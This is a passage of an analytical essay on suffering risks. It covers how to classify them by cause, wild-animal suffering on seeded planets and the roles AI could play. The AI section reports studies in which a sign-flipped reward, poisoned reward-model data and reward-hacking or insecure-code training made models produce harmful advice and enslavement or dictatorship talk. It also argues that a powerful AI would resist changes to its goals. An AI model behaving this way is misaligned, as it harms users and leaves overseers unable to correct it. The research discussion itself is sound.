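Wars are harder to place, because the participants do intend harm. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts man-made extinction risks by how many people it takes to cause them and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. It calls a risk a "commons risk" when many people knowingly cause harm they don't intend, as with global warming, and a "conflict risk" when many people cause harm deliberately. It adds that in most conflicts the harm is only an instrumental goal, and other outcomes would have been better for everyone. Daniel also gave the 2017 talk,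 and its classification is compatible with the paper's. The talk separates conflict from evil intent because the fighters don't value harm for itself, while the paper classes conflict as intentional harm because they use harm as a means.

Each side in a war may intend the harm it inflicts without anyone intending the total harm. If two powers take turns retaliating, and each attack has twice as many victims as the last, a first attack with a thousand victims leads to a thirtieth with more than five hundred billion. Both sides would have rejected that outcome at the start. Each attack counts as agential under the wider test, but the escalation as a whole is closer to the flash crash.

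A single injury can also fall into two categories. Baumann counts the suffering of combatants as one reason a large war might be an s-risk. When a soldier is burned, the enemy intended the injury as a means of winning, while the soldier's own generals foresaw such injuries and accepted them. Civilians who starve because the roads are blocked may be victims of a deliberate siege or of a side effect that neither army considered. Asking how much of a war's suffering belongs to each category makes more sense than giving the whole war one label.

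Conversely, a group can intentionally do something that no member wants. Kavka observes that a group with a collective decision procedure may find it hard to bluff, and the nation in his example fears that spies would discover a bluff. So it may have to issue real orders to retaliate. If the attack comes, the leaders who wrote those orders might be dead and the officers who follow them might all wish the orders didn't exist, but the retaliation would still be the state's deliberate policy.

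Slattery and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in the wider literature on AI risks. They coded each risk by whether humans or AI systems caused it, and put 21% under "Other" because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between the two.

### When the boundary matters

One could reply that the three kinds are only an aid to finding causes, so as long as threats are on the list, it hardly matters under which heading. DiGiovanni presents the kinds as a way to clarify which s-risks are possible and which clusters of scenarios might deserve attention, and Baumann acknowledges that the themes within the agential kind can overlap. Critch and Russell take a similar view of classifications in general. They argue that a classification is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful responses. Sorting risks by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month,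 for example, would give every risk a place but would be useless.

The reply is right for drawing up a list. The boundary also doesn't affect whether something is a suffering catastrophe, since that depends only on the suffering.

The choice of test does matter for claims about a whole category. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of expected future suffering comes from sadism and revenge, 35% from carried-out threats and 60% from side effects. Agential s-risks then account for 5% of the total on the strict test and 40% on the wider one. Two researchers could agree on all three figures and still appear to disagree about whether intentional harm is a minor concern. Daniel's claim that evil intent is a tiny part of the problem is about the strict category, so it would be a mistake to apply it to agential s-risks as Baumann and DiGiovanni use the term.

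It also matters for responses, because agents who relate to suffering differently react to different things. A cheaper painless method would satisfy an indifferent farmer but not someone who needs a threat that hurts. Sadists and threateners also need different treatment, so the strict and wider tests are both too coarse for this purpose. Daniel's separate category for conflict is more useful here than a single agential kind.

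Intention also matters for assigning blame, in both law and ethics. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think holding people responsible for creating catastrophic risks would help prevent such risks, but warn that it also gives people a motive for concealment. The most important distinction here may be between foreseen and unforeseen harm. If a company expects blame only for suffering it knew about, it has a good reason to avoid finding out whether its digital workers can suffer.

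## Wild animals on other planets: suffering that no one causes

A natural s-risk needs no cruelty, greed or conflict. Baumann uses the term for astronomical suffering that happens "without any powerful agents being involved". The main example is wild animals, which starve, fall ill and eat one another whether or not anyone wants them to. Earth's own wild animals can't vastly exceed a baseline that already includes them, so the cases people discuss are about other planets. Animals could come to suffer there in three ways:

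- They evolved there long ago and are suffering now.
- Humans bring them, or send microbes from which animals later evolve.
- Life spreads from one planet to the next without help.

Baumann calls the first and third natural and the second incidental. The second includes terraforming (making a planet habitable) and directed panspermia (deliberately seeding planets with life). People do these things for goals such as a new home or a future for life after Earth, and the animals' suffering is a side effect.

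Suffering that no one causes can look almost identical to incidental suffering. Universe Today's *We Could Spread Life to the Milky Way With Comets* describes how life might spread naturally, when an impact throws a rock carrying microbes into space and the rock lands somewhere hospitable, but the article is mainly about a proposal to spread life on purpose. Suppose one comet carries microbes to a planet by chance and a space agency steers another to an identical planet. The animals that evolve on the two planets may have the same kinds of lives, but only the suffering on the second planet is incidental. A classification by cause should separate these cases, because the space agency could have decided not to send its comet, while no one chose to send the first.

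Some people who want to spread life would accept a version without suffering. Settlers who need breathable air, for example, could make do with plants and microbes. But DiGiovanni thinks the people most likely to spread wildlife are those who value undisturbed nature for itself. Although they don't want animals to suffer, they may feel that a forest without predators or disease isn't really wild.

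### The case that nature is full of suffering

Tomasik sets out the best-known version of the argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009). He starts from the fact that wild animals vastly outnumber those on farms and in laboratories. Many die painfully. A lioness takes five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra, because her teeth are too short to reach its major blood vessels. Birds with salmonella may shiver and waste away for days, and in ice storms birds' feet can freeze to the branch. Fear can also have lasting effects. Mice that researchers exposed to a cat for five minutes still had learning and memory problems weeks later.

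Tomasik thinks wild animals may be suffering even though they often look calm. Predators pick out prey that seems sick or injured, so evolution favours animals that hide their pain. Natural selection also can't favour a painless death over an agonising one, because an animal that is certain to die will leave no more offspring however it feels.

The most important step in the argument concerns how many animals die young. Animal Ethics' *Wild animal suffering video course* explains that in a stable population, only one offspring per parent survives to reproduce, on average. A cane toad can lay more than 25,000 eggs at once. If a pair produced only one such clutch, about 24,998 of the young would die without reproducing. Even a lioness may have 20 cubs in her life, and on average only two of them survive to replace their parents. The philosopher Oscar Horta, quoted by Sivula (2022) in *The Cosmic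 Significance of Directed Panspermia*, concludes that most animals never reach adulthood and that most of their lives contain little besides suffering.

How much this matters depends on when the young become sentient. Suppose a fish lays 10,000 eggs, two of the young live for three years, and the rest die after three days.

| Young that are sentient before an early death | Deaths of sentient animals | Days of sentient life per death |
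|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 1% | about 100 | 24 |
| None | 2 | 1,095 |

If all the young are sentient, there are about three days of life for every death. *Most animals have bad lives* argues that three days can't outweigh a death, because nobody would accept ten minutes of torture for an extra week of life. If none of the young are sentient, early deaths add no suffering, and the question is whether three years of life as a fish outweigh one death. Tomasik might still think they don't, since he would give up several years of life to avoid an average death in the wild.

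Biologists can't yet say which row is closest to the truth. Tomasik cites a European review that found that animals hatched from eggs may become aware earlier than mammals. A mammal fetus has to stay still to avoid injuring its mother, but a chick in a shell has less need to. The review describes chicks as well developed several days before hatching. This doesn't settle when fish become aware, since their larvae hatch in a much less developed state.

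### Good lives in the wild

In 2019 Zach Groff and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng found a mathematical error in Ng's 1995 proof that total suffering in nature exceeds total enjoyment. Ng had derived this conclusion from some assumptions about evolution, but it follows only from a stronger starting assumption, as Tomasik's essay now acknowledges.

There is even an evolutionary argument in the other direction, that newborns' deaths might be less painful than adults'. If a body needs a lot of resources to produce intense pain, natural selection would only weakly favor that capacity in newborns, since nearly all of them will die whatever they feel. This is compatible with Tomasik's point that evolution doesn't soften death, because evolution could give some animals less capacity for pain without making the moment of death gentler.

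Other critics think this view of wild animals' lives is too gloomy. According to Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, prey animals probably don't live in constant fear, because permanent anxiety wouldn't help them survive. They also play, court, explore and raise young, and hunger makes eating more pleasant. Tomasik, however, cites studies of elk that are almost constantly alert when wolves are around, though an alert animal isn't necessarily miserable.

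*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* accepts that nature contains a great deal of suffering but denies that anyone can show it outweighs the happiness. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a recent philosophy paper, says that work by Gregory Mikkelson, by Heather Browning and Walter Veit, and, at least for vertebrates, by York gives some support to the view that happiness outweighs suffering. It considers their arguments weak and says they justify uncertainty at best.

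I think the critics are right that nobody knows whether wild animals experience more suffering than happiness. The pessimistic case depends heavily on people imagining what they would trade to avoid a fish's death, which is a poor way to find out what the fish feels. However, a suffering catastrophe doesn't require suffering to outweigh happiness. Under the usual definitions, happiness doesn't cancel suffering, so the suffering of wildlife on another planet counts towards the total even if most of the animals are glad to be alive. The balance does matter when judging whether it would have been better for the planet to stay empty.

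### Should people seed planets?

That question is central to the debate about directed panspermia. Sivula describes a possible method in which lasers push lightweight probes to nearby stars, magnetic or electric sails slow them down, and the probes drop microbes on lifeless planets. Sivula assumes that humanity could do this within the century.

The case for spreading life to other planets starts from the fact that Earth will stay habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in the galaxy, spreading it could do enormous good. Waiting is risky because humans may die out first, and no other species on Earth could spread life in their place. To support the idea that life is valuable in itself, Sivula imagines the last person alive, who knows that all life on Earth will soon die painlessly. This person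 could save some of it with a fair amount of effort but doesn't bother. Sivula thinks most of us would say this person did something wrong.

Sivula nevertheless concludes that humanity should hold off on seeding other planets for now, mainly because of the risk of multiplying suffering. In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) call for a temporary moratorium for similar reasons. They add that seeding may be irreversible and that the world has no way of coordinating decisions about it. In a popular summary, *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg warns against waiting too long.

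O'Brien takes a stricter position in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), arguing that people who create sentient beings owe them a reasonable chance of flourishing, and that someone who sends microbes to another star can't provide one. This objection doesn't depend on adding up pleasure and pain, so it could hold even if the average animal had a decent life.

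*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* rejects a common reply in conversation, that anyone who objects to new wildlife should also want to get rid of the wildlife on Earth. Its analogy is that conceiving a child whom you intend to abandon is wrong, but that doesn't make it right to kill orphans.

All of this assumes that life elsewhere would resemble life here. Sivula allows that suffering on Earth may be an unfortunate anomaly. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that this is unlikely, because pain is a simple and effective way to steer animals away from injury, illness and predators. Pleasure can steer them too, but the paper cites evidence that punishment does so more effectively than reward. If this is right, the argument also applies to animals that evolved on other planets without human involvement.

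### How many planets it takes

If $N$ planets each repeat Earth's history of animal suffering, the total is $N$ times the historical threshold's baseline, provided that the baseline includes wild animals. So if "vastly" means a thousandfold, a thousand planets are enough to meet the threshold. This comparison is unusually simple because it doesn't require deciding how much a mite's suffering counts, as the same weight applies to both the total and the baseline.

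(Leaving wild animals out of the baseline gives an absurd result. Earth's wild birds and mammals have lived about six million times as many years as all people and farmed land animals combined. On that baseline, a natural suffering catastrophe has already happened here.)

The planets don't have to copy Earth's timetable. If animals have existed on Earth for $T$ years and exist on each of the other planets for $t$ years, in similar numbers, then

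$$\frac{\text{suffering on } N \text{ planets}}{\text{suffering in Earth's past}} = N \cdot \frac{t}{T}.$$

The table takes $T$ to be 500 million years.

| "Vastly" read as | Planets that repeat Earth's history | Planets with animals for 5 billion years | Time needed on a single planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 1 | 5 billion years |
| 100 times | 100 | 10 | 50 billion years |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 100 | 500 billion years |

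One successful seeding mission could therefore be enough, if the planet circles a red dwarf and its animals last for half a trillion years.

A thousand planets is a small number by astronomical standards. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of sustaining life, and Sotala and Gloor cite work suggesting that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Ten million galaxies with a billion such planets each would contain $10^{16}$ of them. If only one in ten trillion of those had a history like Earth's, there would be a thousand planets with such a history.

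The relative threshold is harder to meet, because it compares these animals with everything else that might suffer in the future. A thousand Earths would have about $10^{22}$ animals at any time, including soil arthropods, while one star could power $10^{25}$ emulated brains. If there were a 10% chance that this many emulated minds would suffer as badly and for as long as the animals, the animals would account for only about 1% of expected future suffering. This estimate makes the extremely generous assumption that a mite counts as much as a person, and a lower weight would make the animals' share even smaller.

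It is also debatable whether suffering on a thousand planets counts as one catastrophe. If humans seeded all the planets with life, or life spread to them from one source, the suffering has a common cause. If life began separately on each, the suffering is connected only by natural selection working in similar ways everywhere, which hardly makes it a single event.

### Suffering that already exists

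A risk normally concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Baumann admits in a footnote that "risk" is perhaps inaccurate if natural suffering already exists on an astronomical scale. He keeps the word for simplicity, using it to mean the "risk" that we won't do what we could to reduce the suffering.

Our uncertainty about what already exists can also justify the word "risk". A doctor may say there is a risk that a patient already has cancer, although the patient either has it or doesn't. In the same sense, there is a risk that distant planets have suffering animals, because we don't know whether they do. Baumann includes this possibility under "unknown natural s-risks", where we discover that the universe contains astronomical natural suffering.

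The two readings differ once we know whether the animals exist. If a telescope found animals on a thousand planets, the doctor's kind of risk would be gone because we would know they exist, but Baumann's kind would remain because we might still do nothing. If the animals had all died out a billion years ago, there would have been a suffering catastrophe but neither kind of risk.

Some suffering is also out of reach. Baumann calls it non-influenceable and considers it lamentable but not worth our attention. DiGiovanni discusses only beings in the accessible universe. But even on an accessible planet, some suffering can't be prevented because help takes time to arrive. Help would take at least a billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, which is twice as long as animals have existed on Earth. A history of animal life as long as Earth's could begin and end there before help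 arrived. All of that suffering counts under the historical threshold, but none of it counts under the relative threshold.

### When someone could help and doesn't

Baumann's reading of "risk" creates a problem for the category of natural s-risks. If the risk is that we won't do what we could, then it involves agents, but natural s-risks were supposed to arise without them. In DiGiovanni's summary, natural s-risks could result from future civilisations not making it a priority to reduce unnecessary suffering, which also sounds like a failure by agents.

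If every failure to relieve suffering counted as a cause of it, the category of natural s-risks would be almost empty. Suffering that someone could relieve would be classed as the result of an omission. Only suffering that nobody could relieve would still count as natural, and Baumann advises us to ignore it because it is non-influenceable.

It seems better to separate the question of what causes the suffering from the question of who could stop it. If a swimmer drowns in a natural current while a lifeguard watches, the lifeguard may deserve a great deal of blame, but the current still caused the drowning. Similarly, if a civilisation leaves alien animals to starve, its neglect may be a moral disaster, but the suffering is still natural.

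Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, a civilisation that loves wild nature might deflect an asteroid that would have wiped out all the animals on a distant planet. Predation and disease then continue for another billion years. The civilisation didn't create the animals, but none of this later suffering would have happened without its action. If the suffering that results from terraforming counts as incidental, so does the suffering of those extra billion years, even though the animals' lives are the same as they were before the asteroid.

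### Losing the rescuers

Human extinction could count as a suffering catastrophe if it left suffering animals with nobody to rescue them. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* and *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* both treat the loss of help for Earth's wild animals as a downside of extinction. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* quotes a 2019 passage in which the astronomer Milan Ćirković says that if humanity dies out without colonising space, wild animals will remain subject to "Darwinian misery" on Earth and on countless other planets.

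Wild animal suffering on Earth alone is too small in scale to count as a suffering risk. If the planet stays habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years and animals survive throughout, their future suffering would be two to seven times that of the past 500 million years, which would be terrible but not even a tenfold increase. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* also classifies the suffering of today's wild animals as "extreme but not astronomical".

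The suggestion therefore depends on what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", probes sent to relieve suffering on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but sees several problems with it. One is that nobody has found any aliens. Also, if surviving humans would rescue the animals on a thousand planets but seed two thousand others with equally miserable wildlife, our extinction would reduce total suffering.

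Humans may not be the only possible rescuers either. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or unknown aliens might exist. How humans died out would also matter. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* considers an advanced AI that takes control of Earth's resources and doesn't recreate sentient animals. In that case, there would be no wild animals left on Earth to rescue.

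If animals are already suffering on enough planets, the suffering catastrophe began long before humans existed, and human extinction would make things worse only by removing a chance of ending it. Extinction would count as a suffering catastrophe in its own right only if we judge an event by the difference it makes, and if humans would otherwise have rescued the animals.

### How worrying is the natural kind?

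Baumann considers natural s-risks generally less worrying than the other two kinds, for two reasons. We have seen no alien life, so the evidence doesn't suggest that anything like wild-animal suffering is common in the universe. There is also little reason to expect a new source of astronomical natural suffering to appear.

DiGiovanni argues that the absence of any sign of *intelligent* aliens doesn't show that there are no sentient ones. I find this partly persuasive, because Earth had animals for hundreds of millions of years before any of them built a radio, and an observer looking for signals would have missed them all. But DiGiovanni concedes that the existence of sentient life and the existence of intelligent life are correlated. If planets with animals were very common, some of those animals would probably have developed technology by now, so the lack of signals is at least weak evidence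 that sentient life is rare.

DiGiovanni also gives three reasons why a civilisation that found suffering animals might not help them. It might not care, it might care more about other things (including leaving nature undisturbed), or it might fear making matters worse. Better forecasting would weaken the last reason. Whether people would come to care is harder to predict. They may not feel responsible for suffering they didn't cause. But if people disregard wild animals mostly because they can't help them, concern should grow as technology improves.

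Baumann's second reason depends largely on how Baumann divides the categories. The most obvious way for wild-animal suffering to reach new planets is for people to bring it, and Baumann counts that as incidental. Someone who grouped s-risks by victim instead would put planets that people seeded with life in the same category as planets they never touched, and might find wild-animal suffering considerably more worrying.

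## An AI with almost the right goals: the parts AI can play

An AI that is indifferent to sentient beings has no reason to seek their suffering, though it may cause a great deal of it while pursuing other goals. If an AI's makers try to teach it to care about sentient beings, a small error could lead it to seek their suffering instead. Writers on s-risks call this a near miss.

DiGiovanni explains the danger by looking at the range of goals an agent could have. Most of them, such as making paperclips, don't refer to suffering at all, so most failed attempts to give an AI human values would leave it indifferent. A training process that almost succeeds makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, and an error can then turn the AI in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI tries to maximise

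$$U = aH - bS + G,$$

where $H$ is happiness, $S$ is suffering, $G$ is everything else it aims at, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. For an indifferent AI both weights are zero, and reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. If $b$ is large, the same slip produces an AI that aims for as much suffering as possible.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report a small real example. They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People compared possible continuations, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to write whatever the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the writing close to natural language. With this set-up, the ideal model continues a passage $x$ with the text $y$ with probability

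$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability under the original model, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model therefore still wrote natural language but was trained towards the lowest reward, as if $r$ in the formula had become $-r$. If two equally natural continuations had rewards of $3\beta$ and $-3\beta$, the ideal model would choose the better one about 400 times as often as the worse one, and the reversed model would do the opposite. Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had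 finished.

A near miss requires information about what people dislike and the ability to act on it, and the model kept both. Offensive text isn't suffering, though, and the researchers could fix the bug. A much more powerful AI might not let them. As DiGiovanni notes, an agent judges plans by its current goals, so it will generally try to stop anyone from changing those goals, even ones it has by mistake.

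### A thousand bad examples

Bad training data can also reverse a model's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) did this on purpose with two public reward models trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. They trained each model on another 1,000 comparisons, all about medicine or all about finance, in which the harmful advice was labelled as the better answer.

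Before the medical training, the reward model built on Llama scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test comparisons. Afterward, it scored the harmful answer higher in 88% of them. The figure was 97% for comparisons about law and 55% for those about relationships. The model's score on a standard test of reward models fell only from 83.8 to 78.5. A control version, trained to score polite medical answers above less polite ones, scored the harmful answer higher less than 10% of the time.

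However, the result was much weaker than a reversed sign. Sound advice originally scored 37 points more than harmful advice on average, so a reversed sign would have put harmful advice 37 points ahead. After the medical training, harmful advice led by less than 3 points. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, the model preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time. The training had reduced the angle between the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers from 27.6° to 3.5°, leaving the harmful ones slightly nearer to the direction that produces a high score.

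Language models can change in a similar way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page has abstracts of several experiments that show this. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave such answers in up to half of cases. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing poems that exploited the grading method. One model then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

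These findings weaken the near-miss argument's reassuring claim that most failures lead to indifference. Few possible goals are malicious, but a language model learns from human writing, which contains many cruel characters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* suggests that models contain "personas", bundles of traits that tend to occur together in their training text. If training reinforces one of a villain's traits, it may reinforce the others too. An AI might therefore become malicious even if its developers were not close to giving it the right goals.

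It also seems hard to keep the necessary information out of such a model. Sotala and Gloor point out that if an AI has a representation $V$ of what humans value, a small change could make it maximise $-V$. They cite Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid this by never giving an AI a complete representation of human values, so that it couldn't work out which outcomes people consider worse than death. A model trained on much of what people have written about torture could presumably work this out anyway.

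None of the experiments shows an AI pursuing suffering over time. A cruel answer to a question is weak evidence of a stable goal, and the people who trained the reward models and the insecure-code models deliberately chose bad examples.

### Whose mistake, whose aim

A near miss with a reversed sign is agential if judged by the AI's aims, because the AI wants the suffering for its own sake, but an accident if judged by its makers' aims. DiGiovanni uses the AI's aims and lists near misses under agential s-risks. Under Daniel's division into evil intent, accident and conflict, a near miss would probably be an accident.

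Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. They call this "flawed realization", using Bostrom's term in a narrower sense. One of their examples is an AI that gives too much weight to values from the past. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the "improper" dreams the drugs might cause were worse than the pain.

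| Error | What the AI then aims for | Kind of s-risk, by the AI's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | As much suffering as possible | Agential |
| A painful state mistaken for happiness | As many minds as possible in that state | Disputed |
| Smiles mistaken for happiness | As many smiling minds as possible, some of them in pain | Incidental |
| Animals and digital minds left out | A human utopia that exploits everyone else | Incidental |
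| Too much weight on an outdated value | Propriety, even at the cost of pain | Incidental |
| Too much weight on retribution | Harsh punishment of wrongdoers | Agential |

DiGiovanni thinks an AI with a flawed conception of happiness could "intentionally maximize" the number of suffering minds, which would make the disputed case agential. But a nurse who gives a patient poison, believing it is medicine, intends the injection but not the poisoning. If the AI believes its victims are happy, it is like the nurse. If it knows they are suffering and continues because its goal specifies that state, it is hard to distinguish from a sadist. In both cases it would try to produce more of that state, so the prospects for its victims are equally grim.

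All of these errors could be accidents, though makers who leave out animals may do so deliberately because they don't care about them. The AI would then have the values its makers intended, so this would not be a miss.

### Cause or cure

Sotala and Gloor treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as a possible cause of astronomical suffering and a possible cure for it. They sort outcomes by whether a superintelligence might cause or prevent them.

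| Superintelligence could | Outcome | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent it | Dystopia from bad incentives | Competition rewards whatever works best, even if it makes minds miserable |
| Prevent it | Cruelty with better technology | People keep victims alive indefinitely to punish or torment them |
| Cause it | Suffering subroutines | The AI builds workers that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to control them |
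| Cause it | Mind crime | The AI simulates sentient beings and mistreats them |
| Cause it | Flawed realisation | The AI has almost the right values |

The solution depends on what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Sotala and Gloor mention that nearly everyone might be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to do it. A singleton could impose the change. It could also ban an industry that depended on miserable workers, and no competitor would be left to gain from breaking the ban.

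Their categories describe what an AI creates more than why. Mind crime, for example, can happen in four ways. The AI may care only about humans, it may care about nobody, it may mistreat simulated minds to extort something from a rival, or its makers may have told it to give every living person a planet or galaxy to run without any rules. The first two are incidental and the third is agential. In the fourth, people commit the cruelty and the AI doesn't intervene. If one person in a million were a determined sadist, there would be 8,000 among eight billion people, and each would rule at least a planet.

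The same behaviour can also appear in both halves of the table. When people torment simulated minds, it counts as cruelty with better technology if no superintelligence exists, and as mind crime if one exists and has orders not to interfere.

### Six roles

These cases are easier to tell apart when sorted by the AI's role. The six roles below come from DiGiovanni, from Sotala and Gloor, and from the Center on Long-Term Risk's older essay on astronomical suffering, though none of them lists all six.

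| Role of the AI | How the suffering arises | Causal kind |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent optimiser | The AI uses whatever methods best serve its goal, and some of them hurt | Incidental |
| Agent with harmful goals | The AI wants others to suffer | Agential |
| Party to a conflict | The AI carries out threats, or fights a war that harms sentient beings | Agential for threats, often mixed for wars |
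| Instrument of human rulers | The AI does what cruel or careless people tell it to do | Agential or incidental, depending on the rulers |
| Victim | Someone makes the AI suffer | Agential or incidental |
| Protector | The AI fails to prevent suffering that has another cause | Whatever kind it was already |

AI's only role in natural s-risks is to protect against them. An artificial mind can hardly be the victim of a purely natural s-risk, because somebody has to build the mind.

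An indifferent optimiser would cause suffering as a factory farm does, as a by-product of pursuing another goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk says such an AI might build worker robots, factories and supercomputers that simulate ancient Earths, and expects it to accept suffering "for even the slightest benefit". Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to settle space.

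An AI can acquire harmful goals without a near miss. DiGiovanni suggests that training might favour spite or vengefulness, much as evolution has in humans. For example, if training rewards an AI for its lead over a rival, the AI gains as much reward by taking a point from the rival as by earning one itself. An AI might also copy vengeful behaviour from human writing, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to do in 2023.

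An AI used as an instrument may have no interest in suffering. Without AI, a ruler who wants enemies punished forever has to rely on guards, who can refuse or rebel, and on successors, who may be kinder. An obedient AI removes both problems. The AI causes suffering as a means of obeying, but the ruler wants it for its own sake, so the ruler's aims make the case agential even under the strictest test of intention.

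One AI can have several roles at once. A sentient AI that a dictator forces to guard prisoners is both an instrument and a victim. Classification by role can't replace classification by cause, or the reverse, because role describes how the AI is involved and cause explains why the suffering happens.

### When AI systems fight each other

DiGiovanni's guide argues that the familiar causes of conflict between rational people would apply to AIs too, even though both sides usually lose by fighting and two very intelligent agents ought to be able to foresee this and agree on something better.

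AIs may also be much better than people at making binding commitments, for instance by handing control to a successor whose instructions others can inspect. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how this could go wrong. Two AIs are competing for a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. An AI that sees the other's commitment in time can settle for 40%. But if neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60%, making demands that add up to 120% of the resource.

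The length of the delay matters. Suppose each AI commits at a random moment within the same hour and the other finds out six minutes later. They clash if they commit within six minutes of each other, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%.$$

In practice, both have a reason to commit at the start of the hour rather than at a random moment, because whoever commits first gets the larger share. This makes a clash almost certain.

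A failed negotiation becomes a suffering catastrophe if the AIs have threatened to create suffering, or if the war that follows harms vast numbers of sentient beings. The agenda's main idea is to reduce the damage without changing what either side demands. One method is the surrogate goal, which diverts threats to something harmless. Another is for the AIs to simulate a war and abide by the result. But a very detailed simulation might contain sentient soldiers, whose suffering would be incidental to the AIs' aim of finding out who would have won.

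An AI acting as a protector may be especially exposed to threats. Sotala and Gloor consider giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main values prove faulty. If that goal were to reduce suffering and other superintelligences existed, they could create suffering to force the AI to do what they wanted. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would be immune to this kind of pressure.

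### Alignment is a different question

An AI is aligned if it does what the people who design or use it intend. Whether an outcome is a suffering catastrophe depends only on how much suffering it contains. DiGiovanni concludes that solving alignment is probably neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

Aligning AI with human intentions isn't sufficient to prevent suffering risks, because people may intend things that cause suffering. A malevolent ruler with an aligned AI is more dangerous than one whose AI ignores orders. Ordinary people may want to fill space with life without giving much thought to how that life goes, and an AI that shares their values would help them do it. AIs perfectly aligned with rival governments can also fight each other.

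Sensible rules for keeping an AI aligned can even prevent it from protecting itself against threats. DiGiovanni's agenda describes a case in which developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs has killed everyone, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal that would protect the AI from threats, so it can't adopt one.

Alignment isn't necessary for avoiding s-risks either. If an AI killed everyone and then filled space with unfeeling machines, that would be a complete failure of alignment and an existential catastrophe, but nobody would suffer afterwards. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that if AIs turn out misaligned, it would rather they were indifferent than malicious, cooperative than uncooperative, and confined to Earth than spreading through space.

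Still, better alignment would prevent many s-risks, particularly the incidental ones that an indifferent optimiser would cause. But partial progress might make near misses more likely. The figures in the table are invented to show how this could work. A near miss causes 1,000 units of suffering and success causes none. The two right-hand columns show the expected suffering under different assumptions about an indifferent AI.

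| Quality of alignment | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Success | Expected suffering if an indifferent AI causes 10 units | Expected suffering if it causes 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 1% | 9% | 19 | 910 |
| Good | 50% | 5% | 45% | 55 | 550 |
| Excellent | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 5.5 | 55 |

If indifferent AIs cause little suffering, going from poor to good alignment nearly triples expected suffering, and only excellent alignment reduces it below its starting level. If they cause as much suffering as near misses do, every improvement in alignment reduces the expected amount. People who disagree about whether alignment work reduces s-risks may therefore be disagreeing about how many sentient workers and simulations an indifferent AI would create.

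### Where other classifications put s-risks

Most general classifications of AI risk have no category for suffering on this scale. Grey and Segerie divide risks by cause into misuse (people use AI to do harm), misalignment (the AI pursues the wrong goals) and systemic risks (harm emerges from the way AI fits into society). They mention s-risks in an optional note on severity. Treating s-risks under severity seems reasonable, since they could have any of the three causes.

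However, their causes don't match the three causal kinds of s-risk. A cruel ruler's use of AI is misuse and an agential s-risk. The paperclip maker and the AI with a reversed sign are both cases of misalignment, but the first is an incidental s-risk and the second is agential. An economy that depends on miserable digital workers could be a systemic risk even if every AI in it did its job as intended. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many risks don't fit into one category and give interactions between several AIs as an example, so conflict between AIs doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

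Other schemes leave s-risks out by design. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only futures in which everyone dies. It notes that TASRA, Critch and Russell's classification by intent, doesn't treat the death of all humans separately. An AI that kept billions of people alive in misery would fit into TASRA but not into the 2025 taxonomy, because those people would survive.

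The Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists to reduce s-risks, concentrates on two of the six roles. Its previous empirical agenda, set out in Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, was mainly about AIs that deliberately cause suffering during conflicts with each other. The agenda on safe Pareto improvements now covers conflict, while the agenda on personas extends this work to AIs that want others to suffer for reasons unrelated to conflict, such as sadism, spite or a desire to punish. Both agendas are about agential s-risks, several of which the Center has described as among the largest in expectation.

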